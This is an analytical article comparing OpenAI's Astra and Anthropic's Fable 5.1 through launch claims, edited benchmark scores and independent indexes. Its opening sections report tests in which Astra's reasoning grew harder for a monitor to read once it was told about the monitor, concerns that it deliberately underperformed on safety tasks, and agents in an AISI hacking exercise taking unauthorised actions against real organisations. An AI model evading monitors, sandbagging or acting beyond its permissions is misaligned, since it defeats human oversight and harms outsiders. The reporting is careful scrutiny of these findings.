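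On 4 September, The Next Web described Astra in a headline as "a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight", and attributed this to OpenAI's launch material. In the 5 September copy of the launch post, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in "tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring". The headline presents an ability tested under instruction as something Astra tries to do by itself.

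The system card partly supports the headline. It reports cases of Astra trying to evade monitoring "by simply being aware of being monitored". OpenAI hadn't seen this in Sol. In the main example, OpenAI had told Astra to attack the honeypot. When OpenAI didn't mention a monitor, one that read Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks.

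Astra sometimes becomes harder to monitor without being asked to. But OpenAI had told it to misbehave in this test, and it may have taken the mention of a monitor as a hint. In the test of deliberate mistakes, telling Astra about the monitor made no clear difference. The Next Web's wording would be fair if it included these conditions. Without them, it implies that Astra tries to escape supervision in ordinary use, which neither the launch post nor these tests establish.

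AISI's findings don't support the stronger wording either. In the system card, AISI reported that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but AISI hadn't directly tested whether Astra succeeds in doing so. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the findings in the same terms. In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra deceived outside developers about its code, but those developers weren't supervising it.

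Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) more accurately described Astra as better at avoiding monitoring. The day after its headline, The Next Web (2026) also used narrower wording, saying its launch report had been about Astra's reasoning becoming harder to monitor. Some people at OpenAI are more worried than the official wording suggests. Transformer, an AI policy publication, quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked. His opinion is well informed, but OpenAI's tests show only that Astra can deliberately underperform when told to.

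### Outside tests of both companies' models

AISI has seen models from both companies misbehave in the same exercise, though not Astra or Fable 5.1. On 28 July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and live internet access. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in ten runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions in total by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Sol. OpenAI attributed two of them to Sol, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5.

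The July results are a poor guide to the September comparison, though they look bad for Anthropic. The actions came from only ten runs, and the counts aren't adjusted for how many times each model ran. AISI hadn't told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, and it acknowledged that this may have caused the actions. Astra also did worse than Sol in AISI's later simulations, so Sol's good result in July can't be assumed to apply to Astra.

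AISI's later work doesn't rank the two companies' models either. Its September study compared Astra only with other OpenAI models. In October, AISI published a separate investigation of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack in the July incident. To test OpenAI's claim properly, an outside body would need to run Astra and Fable 5.1 on the same unfamiliar tasks, both with and without the protections customers get.

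The decline in monitorability may not be specific to OpenAI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening across the leading models AISI has tested before release, some faster than AISI expected.

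## Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI kept editing the scores in its launch post after publishing it. On 3 September, the post's FrontierMath Tier 4 score for Fable 5.1 was almost ten points lower in the evening than it had been that afternoon. By 5 September, OpenAI had restored the original score. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post for Fortune and reported this change and several others in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

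The edits changed how large Astra's lead looked, but not whether Astra or a Claude model led on any benchmark. One edit made Anthropic's newest model look much weaker at mathematics on the evening when most readers first saw the post.

### The post's withdrawal and return

The Internet Archive saves dated copies of web pages. Forlini compared the scores in the copies it made on 3 September with one another and with the live page on 4 September. She also had a draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists under embargo, which means they had agreed not to publish before a set time. The afternoon went as follows, in US Eastern time:

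- **2:00 p.m.** The embargo ended. Franzen's article for VentureBeat, written with launch materials that OpenAI had supplied in advance, appeared at this time. OpenAI published its own post shortly afterwards and then withdrew it.
- **2:23 p.m.** The Internet Archive made its first copy.
- **3:11 p.m.** It made its fifth copy, in which Astra's hallucination rate was still the same as in the first.
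- **3:32 p.m.** OpenAI linked to the post on X, but the link led to an error message. Altman shared it again at 3:50 p.m. and mentioned "a little snag".
- **About 4:50 p.m.** Fortune was able to open the page.
- **5:20 p.m.** The Internet Archive made its sixth copy, in which scores on five benchmarks had changed. Forlini gives the time as 5:17 p.m. in one place.

The archive still had the original version at 3:11 p.m., so at least some visitors could probably load the post until then. The new scores appeared within the next two hours or so. Forlini reports that they were there when OpenAI republished the post, but without a copy from between 3:11 and 5:17 p.m., nobody outside the company can check the exact time.

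OpenAI gave Fortune three explanations for the withdrawal. It first blamed a bug in its content management system, then an internet outage. Finally, it said it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the benchmark figures.

Some evidence supports an outage. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, mentions a "global AI outage" on the evening before the launch, Beijing time, but doesn't connect it to the missing post. OpenAI itself dropped the outage as an explanation. The newsletter Latent Space noted a "broken/late blog post" among users' complaints about the launch.

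### What OpenAI changed

The table lists the changes that Forlini found and a later change to Fable 5's score. Figures are percentages, and a lower hallucination rate is better.

| Model and benchmark | Values in order | Whom the change favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 → 78 → 83 (uncertain) → 87.8 | Astra, until OpenAI reversed it |
| Fable 5, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 → 90.2 | Anthropic |
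| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6 → 58.1 | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5 → 56.4 | Anthropic |
| Astra, internal hallucination test | 4.2 → 2 → 4.2 | Astra, until reversed |
| Sol, internal hallucination test | 12.2 → 9.4 → 12.2 | Sol, until reversed |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83 → 80.5 → 83 | Astra, until reversed |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5 → 11.5 → 5.5 | Sol, until reversed |
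| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7 → 57.9 | Astra |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 98.6 (press draft) → 99.9 | Astra |

Eight of these figures changed between the first archived copy and the evening copy. Four changes made Astra look better, by improving its score or lowering another model's. The other four improved the scores of models OpenAI compared with Astra.

By 5 September, OpenAI had returned five of the eight changed scores to their original values. The three remaining changes helped Anthropic more than OpenAI, since two raised Claude scores on HealthBench Professional and the third raised Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 0.2 points.

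This makes some press summaries too strong. Forlini's opening paragraph mentions that scores for Anthropic's models got worse, but her article gives only one Claude score that fell and two that rose. The Next Web acknowledged the two increases but still concluded that "the pattern runs mostly one way", which is wrong by number of changes. The best argument for that view is that the largest change to any Claude figure was the fall in Fable 5.1's mathematics score.

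### Fable 5.1's mathematics score

A score of 78% means 32 correct answers out of 41, compared with 36 for the original 87.8%. Astra answered 40 correctly, so the lower score widened its lead from four problems to eight.

It also made luck a much less likely explanation. If Astra solved every problem on which the two models differed, the probability that one of two equally good models would get such a lead by chance fell from one in eight to one in 128. A reader who saw the post on launch evening had good reason to think Astra was clearly better at this test than Fable 5.1, but OpenAI's restored figures don't establish that.

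What happened next is less clear. Forlini wrote on 4 September that Fable 5.1's score was "back up to 83%", and The Next Web reported on 6 September that it had "settled" there. But the copy of OpenAI's post stored on 5 September lists 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for Sol, as do five translated copies from 10 September, in Spanish, Japanese, Filipino, Dutch and Chinese. The score settled at 87.8%, so The Next Web's article was already out of date when it appeared.

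Whether Fable 5.1's score was ever 83% is harder to establish. The Next Web took the number from Fortune, as did ifeng's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), so Forlini is the only independent source for it. There are two plausible explanations:

- OpenAI raised the score in two steps, first to 83% and then to 87.8%. An 83% score would correspond to 34 correct answers, so it is a possible result.
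- Forlini accidentally gave Fable 5.1 the score that belonged to Sol. She reports that Sol also returned to 83% that day, and Sol's column is next to Fable 5.1's in the table.

A slip seems slightly more likely, because Forlini's article also gives Astra's published ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.99%, while the stored copies of the post and ARC Prize's own table have 99.9%. But without a copy of the post from 4 September, the first explanation remains possible. In either case, the 78% figure was online for no more than about 29 hours.

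OpenAI later changed the same row again, this time in Anthropic's favour. The older Fable 5 has 87.8% in the English copy of 5 September and 90.2% in the Spanish, Japanese and Filipino copies of 10 September. The increase is equal to one more correct answer, and it cuts Astra's mathematics lead over the best Claude score from four problems to three. The Dutch and Chinese copies of 10 September still have 87.8%. They appear to contain an older version of the table, since they compare Astra with Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

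### The health, hallucination and hacking scores

On HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 gained 1.5 points and Opus 5 gained 1.9. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on this benchmark, so the increases can't have come from an updated leaderboard. Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused, but it would have had to answer most of the questions for its own improvement to account for Fable 5.1's. OpenAI more likely changed something that affected both models, such as the settings or the grading. If Astra's score stayed at 63.4%, its lead over Fable 5.1 shrank from 6.8 points to 5.3.

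The hallucination test measures how often a model makes false claims about its own abilities. Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, and then both went back up. In the evening copy, Astra made such claims about a fifth as often as Sol, down from about a third. Because the two rates moved together, a change in the test or its grading is again a more likely cause than luck. The edits did not affect the comparison with Anthropic, because OpenAI published no Claude score on the test.

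The same is true of the edits to the test built from 20 recent Chrome flaws, but OpenAI's explanations are hard to reconcile. The company told Fortune that it might restore Sol's original 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and by 5 September it had done so. Yet OpenAI called the 5.5% "an artifact" in a footnote, saying it resulted from a turn limit that real customers using Sol at maximum effort wouldn't face.

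According to the first explanation, the higher score overstates what a customer would get from Sol, while according to the footnote, the lower score understates it. Both could be true if the 11.5% run used a special reasoning level as well as looser limits, but then neither score reflects what a customer would get.

### The draft score on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score changed before publication, from 98.6% in the press draft to 99.9% in the published post. OpenAI told Fortune that it always checks its results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. It also said that the harness, the reasoning level and other factors affect scores.

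ARC Prize reported that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI may have first published the result from the highest effort setting and then switched to the best result from any setting, which is the rule it states below its tables. That switch wouldn't have required rerunning the test or altering a result. This is an inference from matching numbers, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

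The Filipino copy's introduction gives the ARC-AGI-3 score as 99%, while the other copies give 99.9%. The translator may have worked from the earlier draft, since 98.6% rounds to 99% and OpenAI's introduction also rounds Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath to 98%. The translator may also just have dropped the decimal.

The switch left the post citing results from two different runs. The 5 September copy quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That finding comes from the run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, while the 99.9% in OpenAI's own text comes from the other run. The choice of effort setting adds only 1.3 points to Astra's lead over Opus 5, so it hardly affects the comparison with Anthropic.

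### OpenAI's explanation of the edits

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on three things:

- the checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model from a particular stage of its development;
- the scaffold, another word for the harness;
- the particular run that the company reports.

It described the edits as fixes to make the numbers "our best estimate of available model performance", so that users could make meaningful comparisons.

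Noise is a reasonable explanation for the smaller changes. Each problem on FrontierMath Tier 4 is worth 2.4 points, so Sol's temporary drop was one answer. Fable 5.1's drop was four answers, or nearly ten points, which is more than "a few". The choice of checkpoint can't explain it either, because OpenAI can choose between unreleased versions of its own models but not of Anthropic's.

The remaining explanations are a different harness, a different run, a different source or a mistake. Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes other companies' scores from published leaderboards, so it may have switched from one published figure to another and back.

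The reversals are a bigger problem for OpenAI's account. If the evening figures were its best estimates, it is odd that the company abandoned five of the eight within two days. For those five, either the fix or the reversal was wrong. OpenAI gave a specific reason only for Sol's hacking score.

OpenAI's process for publishing scores makes honest mistakes plausible. According to Forlini, different research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication. If that team republished the post in a hurry, it could have mixed figures from different runs or drafts. The conflicting tables in the translated copies show that OpenAI had trouble keeping its versions consistent.

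### The charge of "benchmaxxing"

Some AI experts instead suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest possible score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who research AI at Stanford University, told Fortune that a company can do this "in a very tight timeframe" and that the result is "better for their marketing". They also criticised the system card for giving "barely any details" about the hallucination test, such as how many questions it has.

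The criticism of the missing details is well founded, because without the number of questions, readers can't work out whether a change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance. Reuel and Hardy explained how OpenAI could have improved its scores and why it might want to, but Fortune's article contains no evidence that OpenAI reran tests until it liked the results.

The edits also don't fit the charge of benchmaxxing well, because a company doing that would keep its better scores, and OpenAI gave up Astra's improved hallucination rate within about a day. Astra's only lasting gain after first publication was 0.2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Forlini suggests that rerunning the test could explain this gain, which may be true, but the gain is much smaller than the score for one of the benchmark's 66 tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 score is a better example of choosing the most flattering result, although OpenAI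 discloses the choice.

Forlini compares the episode with a 2025 dispute over Meta's Llama 4 models. Meta denied reports that it had published scores from an internal version instead of the one it released. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Nobody at OpenAI has made a similar admission about Astra.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the checkpoint, settings, harness and grading are still changing. The updates didn't surprise him, but he wanted companies to say what had changed about a test whenever they revised a score.

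Chen's explanation works well for the change from 98.6% to 99.9%, which OpenAI made before publication. It is less convincing for the later reversals, because OpenAI had already published one set of scores by the evening of 3 September. Under his proposed rule, a one-line note beside Fable 5.1's score could have shown readers whether the 78% came from a new run or a typing error.

### Whether OpenAI meant to mislead

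The archived copies are good evidence of which scores OpenAI published and roughly when. They show that the post temporarily understated Fable 5.1's mathematics score, by OpenAI's own later figures, while many people were reading it for the first time. They don't show who changed the score or why.

Some evidence counts against a deliberate attempt to make Anthropic look bad. In the evening copy, OpenAI lowered one Claude score but raised two others. It also raised Sol's hacking score, which made Astra's progress look less impressive.

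The timing of the reversals weakens them as evidence of good faith. Fortune was asking OpenAI about the changes before Fortune published its article, and the first stored copy with Fable 5.1 back at 87.8% dates from the day after publication. OpenAI may have found the error itself, or it may have corrected the score because a reporter had noticed. The changing explanations for the withdrawal also make it harder to believe OpenAI's claim that the scores had nothing to do with it. OpenAI would have to publish the dates and settings of the test runs behind each version to settle the matter.

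OpenAI does declare revisions in its system card for Astra, which opens with a dated change log. In an entry for 22 September, for example, OpenAI says it revised Astra's HealthBench values to correct a misconfiguration. The log doesn't list the old values. The launch post has probably had far more readers, but the stored copies of it have no such log.

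## What independent evaluators measured

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, neither of which sells its own models, each combine many benchmarks into a single score per model. Artificial Analysis scored Astra five points below Fable 5.1 on launch day. Within a week, after Artificial Analysis changed its tests, the two models were level. Epoch AI scored Astra slightly above Fable 5.1.

### How Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index

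Artificial Analysis runs a set of benchmarks itself and takes a weighted average of the scores. When OpenAI released Astra, the index was at version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists nine tests in that version:

- GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model carries out work over many steps;
- SciCode, which consists of programming problems from scientific research;
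- Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and CritPt, which ask hard academic questions (in CritPt's case, about physics);
- AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and how often a model guesses when it doesn't know;
- AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents.

One model's lead over another on the index is the sum of its leads on the separate tests, each multiplied by the test's weight. A ten-point lead on a test weighted 10% adds one point. The ranking can therefore change when Artificial Analysis swaps a test or adjusts a weight, even if both models stay the same.

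### The launch-day scores

On 3 September, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points, the same as Sol and five fewer than Fable 5.1. OpenAI printed almost the same scores in its own table. LeMagIT (2026), a French IT trade site, reported on 4 September that neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI, another independent tester, had found a major advance. The site named coding agents and fewer hallucinations as Astra's main strengths.

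Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Some models lower this rate by declining more questions, including ones they could have answered, which reduces their accuracy. Astra's accuracy instead rose by four points.

Astra's Elo rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's on GDPval-AA, which compares models head-to-head on work tasks from 44 occupations. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Sol would win about 56% of the time. Artificial Analysis also observed that Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Astra may have stopped before it had done its best work, though the number of turns alone doesn't prove this.

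### Two revisions within a week

Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index the day after the launch. Version 4.2 added two tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the best models had become too good to tell apart. AA-Briefcase simulates office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis also corrected some answer keys and stopped marking slow but correct code as wrong.

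Fable 5.1 still led on version 4.2. Astra came second, but it was now four points ahead of Sol instead of level with it.

Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 under version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis had adopted by 9 September. Opus 5 scored 51, Fable 5 scored 50 and Sol scored 47. The new version replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and τ³-Banking with Artificial Analysis's own version of AutomationBench, the test of office work. Artificial Analysis has since rewritten its launch article around these scores, so the article no longer shows the original five-point deficit.

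The table gives the weights in version 4.3. A dash means that Artificial Analysis' announcements don't compare the two models on that test.

| Test | Weight | New since 4.1.1 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | yes | Fable 5.1 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | no | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | yes | Astra |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | yes | Astra |
| SciCode | 10% | no | Fable 5.1 |
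| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | no | – |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 5% | no | – |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | yes | Astra |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | 5% | no | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | no | – |
| CritPt | 10% | no | – |

All three models scored lower on the new version because the tests were harder. Astra's score fell the least, by 8 points, compared with 13 for Fable 5.1 and 14 for Sol.

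New or upgraded tests make up 40% of version 4.3. If the other 60% had contributed as much to the gap as before, Astra's score relative to Fable 5.1 would have needed to be 12.5 points higher on the new or upgraded tests than on the ones they replaced (5/0.4).

The published scores show some of that swing. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and, when version 4.2 came out, by 33.2% to 26.2% on GDP.pdf. At a weight of 10%, each lead adds about 0.7 points to Astra's score relative to Fable 5.1's. On AutomationBench, Astra completed 9.5 percentage points more tasks. The index uses a partial-credit score instead, where a similar gap would add about half a point.

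Together, these three tests account for about two of the five points. At least three more must come from changes to the rest of the index. Artificial Analysis may have removed tests on which Fable 5.1 had a large lead, or given them less weight, and its grading corrections may also have helped Astra.

The first revision came one day after a major launch and improved the new model's position, which looks suspicious. However, Artificial Analysis said it had been building the next full version for months and had "deliberately held back updates" during recent launches. The revisions also made it harder for a company to train its model for the index, because private tests, whose tasks or answers AI companies can't see, rose from 20% of the weight to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. Version 4.2 would also have been a poor way to help OpenAI, because its largest addition was a test that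 Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 led.

The tie is a result of rounding. Fable 5.1 at maximum effort must have scored higher than Astra by less than a point, because Artificial Analysis's chart of score against cost marks it as a model that no cheaper model equals or beats, and Astra is cheaper. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it means that Astra wasn't ahead of Fable 5.1 on any of the three versions.

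### Tokens and cost

Astra's clearest advantage over Fable 5.1 was its cost. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it calculates cost per task by dividing what it spent on running the index by the number of tasks. On version 4.1.1, Astra cost $1.67 per task, less than half as much as the older Fable 5. Version 4.3 allows a direct comparison with Fable 5.1:

| Version 4.3, maximum effort | Astra | Fable 5.1 |
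|---|---|---|
| Index score | 53 | 53 |
| Cost per task | $3.26 | $7.63 |
| Output tokens per task | 27,000 | 78,000 |
| Output speed, tokens per second | 66 | 69 |

Astra reached the same score for 57% less. The models have the same list price, so the saving comes mainly from Astra processing less text. At $50 per million output tokens, the extra 51,000 tokens that Fable 5.1 writes cost about $2.55, nearly three-fifths of the $4.37 difference. Most of the remainder is probably input, because an agent that takes more turns rereads its history more often.

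Astra should also finish sooner. At the listed speeds, it would write the output for an average task in about seven minutes, compared with 19 minutes for Fable 5.1. These times exclude waiting for tools and reading the input.

Customers can save money by running Fable 5.1 at low reasoning effort, but Astra is still cheaper at that setting. On Artificial Analysis' comparison page, Fable 5.1 scores 47 and costs $2.37 per task at low effort, while Astra scores 46 and costs $0.82.

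On launch day, SentiSense wrote that Astra would have to win on measured cost per finished task, and Astra did. The saving may be less valuable on long office projects, where Fable 5.1 scored higher. On the same comparison page, with both models at maximum effort, Fable 5.1 also leads in all four professional fields listed, but only its lead in medicine and health is large (58 to 52). The other scores are 56 to 55 in finance and accounting, 60 to 57 in strategy and operations, and 60 to 59 in law.

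### Coding agents as products

On launch day, Astra scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index, and Fable 5.1 scored 70. After Artificial Analysis added Terminal-Bench 4.0 to the index, both scored 62.

Each model ran in its own company's coding program, Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. Artificial Analysis describes the index as a test of "model and harness pairs" in an announcement kept by The Code, a technology newsletter. A three-point lead could therefore come from a better model, a better program or a better fit between the two. This is the right comparison for a developer choosing between the companies' products, because few people use either model without such a program, but it is weaker evidence for OpenAI's claim that Astra itself is "the best model for software engineering".

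The index appears to be a plain average of three tests. Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 62% on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests question answering about a codebase, and 68% on DeepSWE. Those scores average exactly 62. With only three tests, a change in one score moves the index a lot. Astra scored 19 points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench, which accounts for more than six points of its seven-point lead on the index.

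Terminal-Bench 4.0 also appears in the Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that doesn't favour any company's model. Astra scored 59.1% there, three points more than it did in Codex. Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, below the 55.8% Anthropic reported for it in Claude Code. Astra therefore leads by seven points in the common harness, but the two models score about the same in their own companies' products.

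Even the seven-point lead could be due to chance. Artificial Analysis ran each model on the 66 tasks three times, for 198 attempts per model. Even if those attempts were all independent, the standard error of the gap would be about five points.

Astra was also cheaper on coding, though by a smaller margin. It cost $7.09 per task, about 40% less than Fable 5.1, which implies roughly $12 for that model. Opus 5 scored two points lower than Astra and cost about $10.

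### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on a single scale without averaging their scores. An average has a serious weakness when different models have taken different tests, because a model that took only the easy ones would look too good. Epoch instead estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and looks for the values that best fit all the results together. In outline, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

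score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A high score on a hard benchmark raises the estimate of C much more than the same score on an easy one.

The scale's units are arbitrary, and it has no maximum. According to a secondary account on the site *3768.Δ4m Academic*, Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

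Before Epoch revised its method in November, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported these scores:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
| Sol | 162 | – | – |

Astra had the highest general score at the time, and its mathematics score was a record. But Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering, a bigger gap than Astra's overall lead. A version of the index with a larger share of coding benchmarks could have put Fable 5.1 first.

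This split fits a longer pattern. In May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better on coding tests than their general scores would predict. They had done worse on mathematics, though the gap seemed to be narrowing.

Two points is a small lead. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so two points is about seven weeks of progress. The scores are also uncertain. For the early reasoning models in Epoch's data, the 90% intervals (the ranges likely to contain the true value) are roughly three to five points wide. If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 are similarly wide, they overlap.

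Epoch's November revision made Astra's lead look much more secure. The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible scores for each model, with their probabilities. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%.

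Two things probably explain why this figure is so high when the earlier gap was only two points. First, Astra's score had risen to 169, so its lead had probably grown, although the newsletter doesn't give a new score for Fable 5.1. Second, the gap between two scores can be more certain than either score. If Epoch has misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark used to score both models, the error moves both scores in the same direction and mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

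The 99% still depends on the method's assumptions, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to one that could matter for Astra. In the formula above, a score of exactly 100% implies infinite capability, so a perfect score has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. Replacing it with 99% puts a(C − D) at 4.6, while 99.9% puts it at 6.9, about 50% higher. OpenAI reported three scores above 97% for Astra, so this choice may affect Astra more than most models. It is unknown whether a different rule would change Astra's position relative to Fable 5.1.

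The 99% also refers to general capability as Epoch's mix of benchmarks defines it. It isn't the chance that Astra will do better on a particular customer's work, and Fable 5.1 still leads in software engineering.

### OpenAI's claims, field by field

These results support some of OpenAI's claims much better than others.

| OpenAI's claim | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most intelligent: Intelligence Index at launch | 61 | 66 | Fable 5.1 ahead |
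| Most intelligent: Intelligence Index v4.3 | 53 | 53 | level |
| Most intelligent: Epoch index | 166 | 164 | Astra ahead |
| Best for software engineering: Coding Agent Index at launch | 67 | 70 | Fable 5.1 ahead |
| Best for software engineering: Coding Agent Index, 9 September | 62 | 62 | level |
| Best for software engineering: Epoch's software score | 164 | 167 | Fable 5.1 ahead |
| State of the art in professional work: AutomationBench, tasks completed | 41.6% | 32.1% | Astra ahead |
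| State of the art in professional work: GDP.pdf | 33.2% | 26.2% | Astra ahead |

OpenAI's case is strongest in **mathematics**. Astra's record score from Epoch draws on several benchmarks, so it is better evidence than the four-problem lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4.

In **software engineering**, the evidence goes against OpenAI's claims. Astra did not beat Fable 5.1 in any of the three results, and OpenAI's own table shows no clear lead over the best Claude models on public coding tests. Astra's advantage for developers is similar performance for less money.

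On **professional work**, Astra's ranking depends on the kind of task. Artificial Analysis ran AutomationBench, which consists of short, rule-bound jobs in business software, and closely reproduced Astra's ten-point lead in OpenAI's table. On AA-Briefcase, which is closer to a long consulting project, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both beat Astra. OpenAI's phrase "state-of-the-art" is therefore fair for short, rule-bound jobs but wrong for longer project work.

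In science, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on SciCode, but Astra is far ahead on Terminal-Bench Science, according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' index doesn't test operating a computer by mouse and keyboard or attacking software, so its rankings can't confirm or refute OpenAI's claims about computer use and cybersecurity.

Fable 5.1 came first in LMArena's public ranking of agents, but its error bars overlapped Astra's, according to the blog of Improvado, a marketing-software company. This account is second-hand, and a lead within the error bars would be weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is better.

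### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

Both companies replaced these models in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. OpenAI priced the new model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% below the original Astra.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on version 5 of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, five points more than its predecessor. Two and a half months after the original Astra's release, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task.

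Results by field are also mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench Science, while Fable 5.2 leads on physics reasoning, factual knowledge and a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 1,318 to 1,271 at building interactive 3D scenes, as judged by human graders, and by 79 to 75 on an early test of controlling robots.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists coding among the improvements, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as the original Astra on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.2 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 59%, compared with 51% for the original in September. The test version has changed since then, so the increase may not be real.

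On Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above the original Astra. At the usual rate of progress, a gain that size would take about four months, but Fable 5.2 came out only nine or ten weeks after Astra. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. GPT-6.2 Astra came out after they wrote, and by 17 November it and Fable 5.2 held the top two places.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in the 26 November results of its GDPx benchmark. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields that the firm considers most valuable for advanced AI, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results, nevertheless calls GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering. It describes Fable 5.2 as "smart but expensive".

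When GDPx appeared at the start of November, the best model scored only 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). The benchmark has 206 tasks, so a score near 12% has a standard error of more than two points, and small differences in rank mean little.

Epoch also gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

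## Reports from people who used both models

The benchmarks didn't settle OpenAI's claims about computer use and professional work. On a rough estimate, Astra and Fable 5.1 were about level at operating a desktop, and which one did better at office work depended on the kind of task. People who tried both models on their own work mostly preferred Astra for operating a computer, while several preferred Fable 5.1 for building complicated software. Most of these users knew which model they were using and judged the results themselves.

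### The customers OpenAI quoted

OpenAI's launch post includes praise from customers who had used Astra before its release. None of them names a Claude model.

| Customer | What it praised | What it compared Astra with |
|---|---|---|
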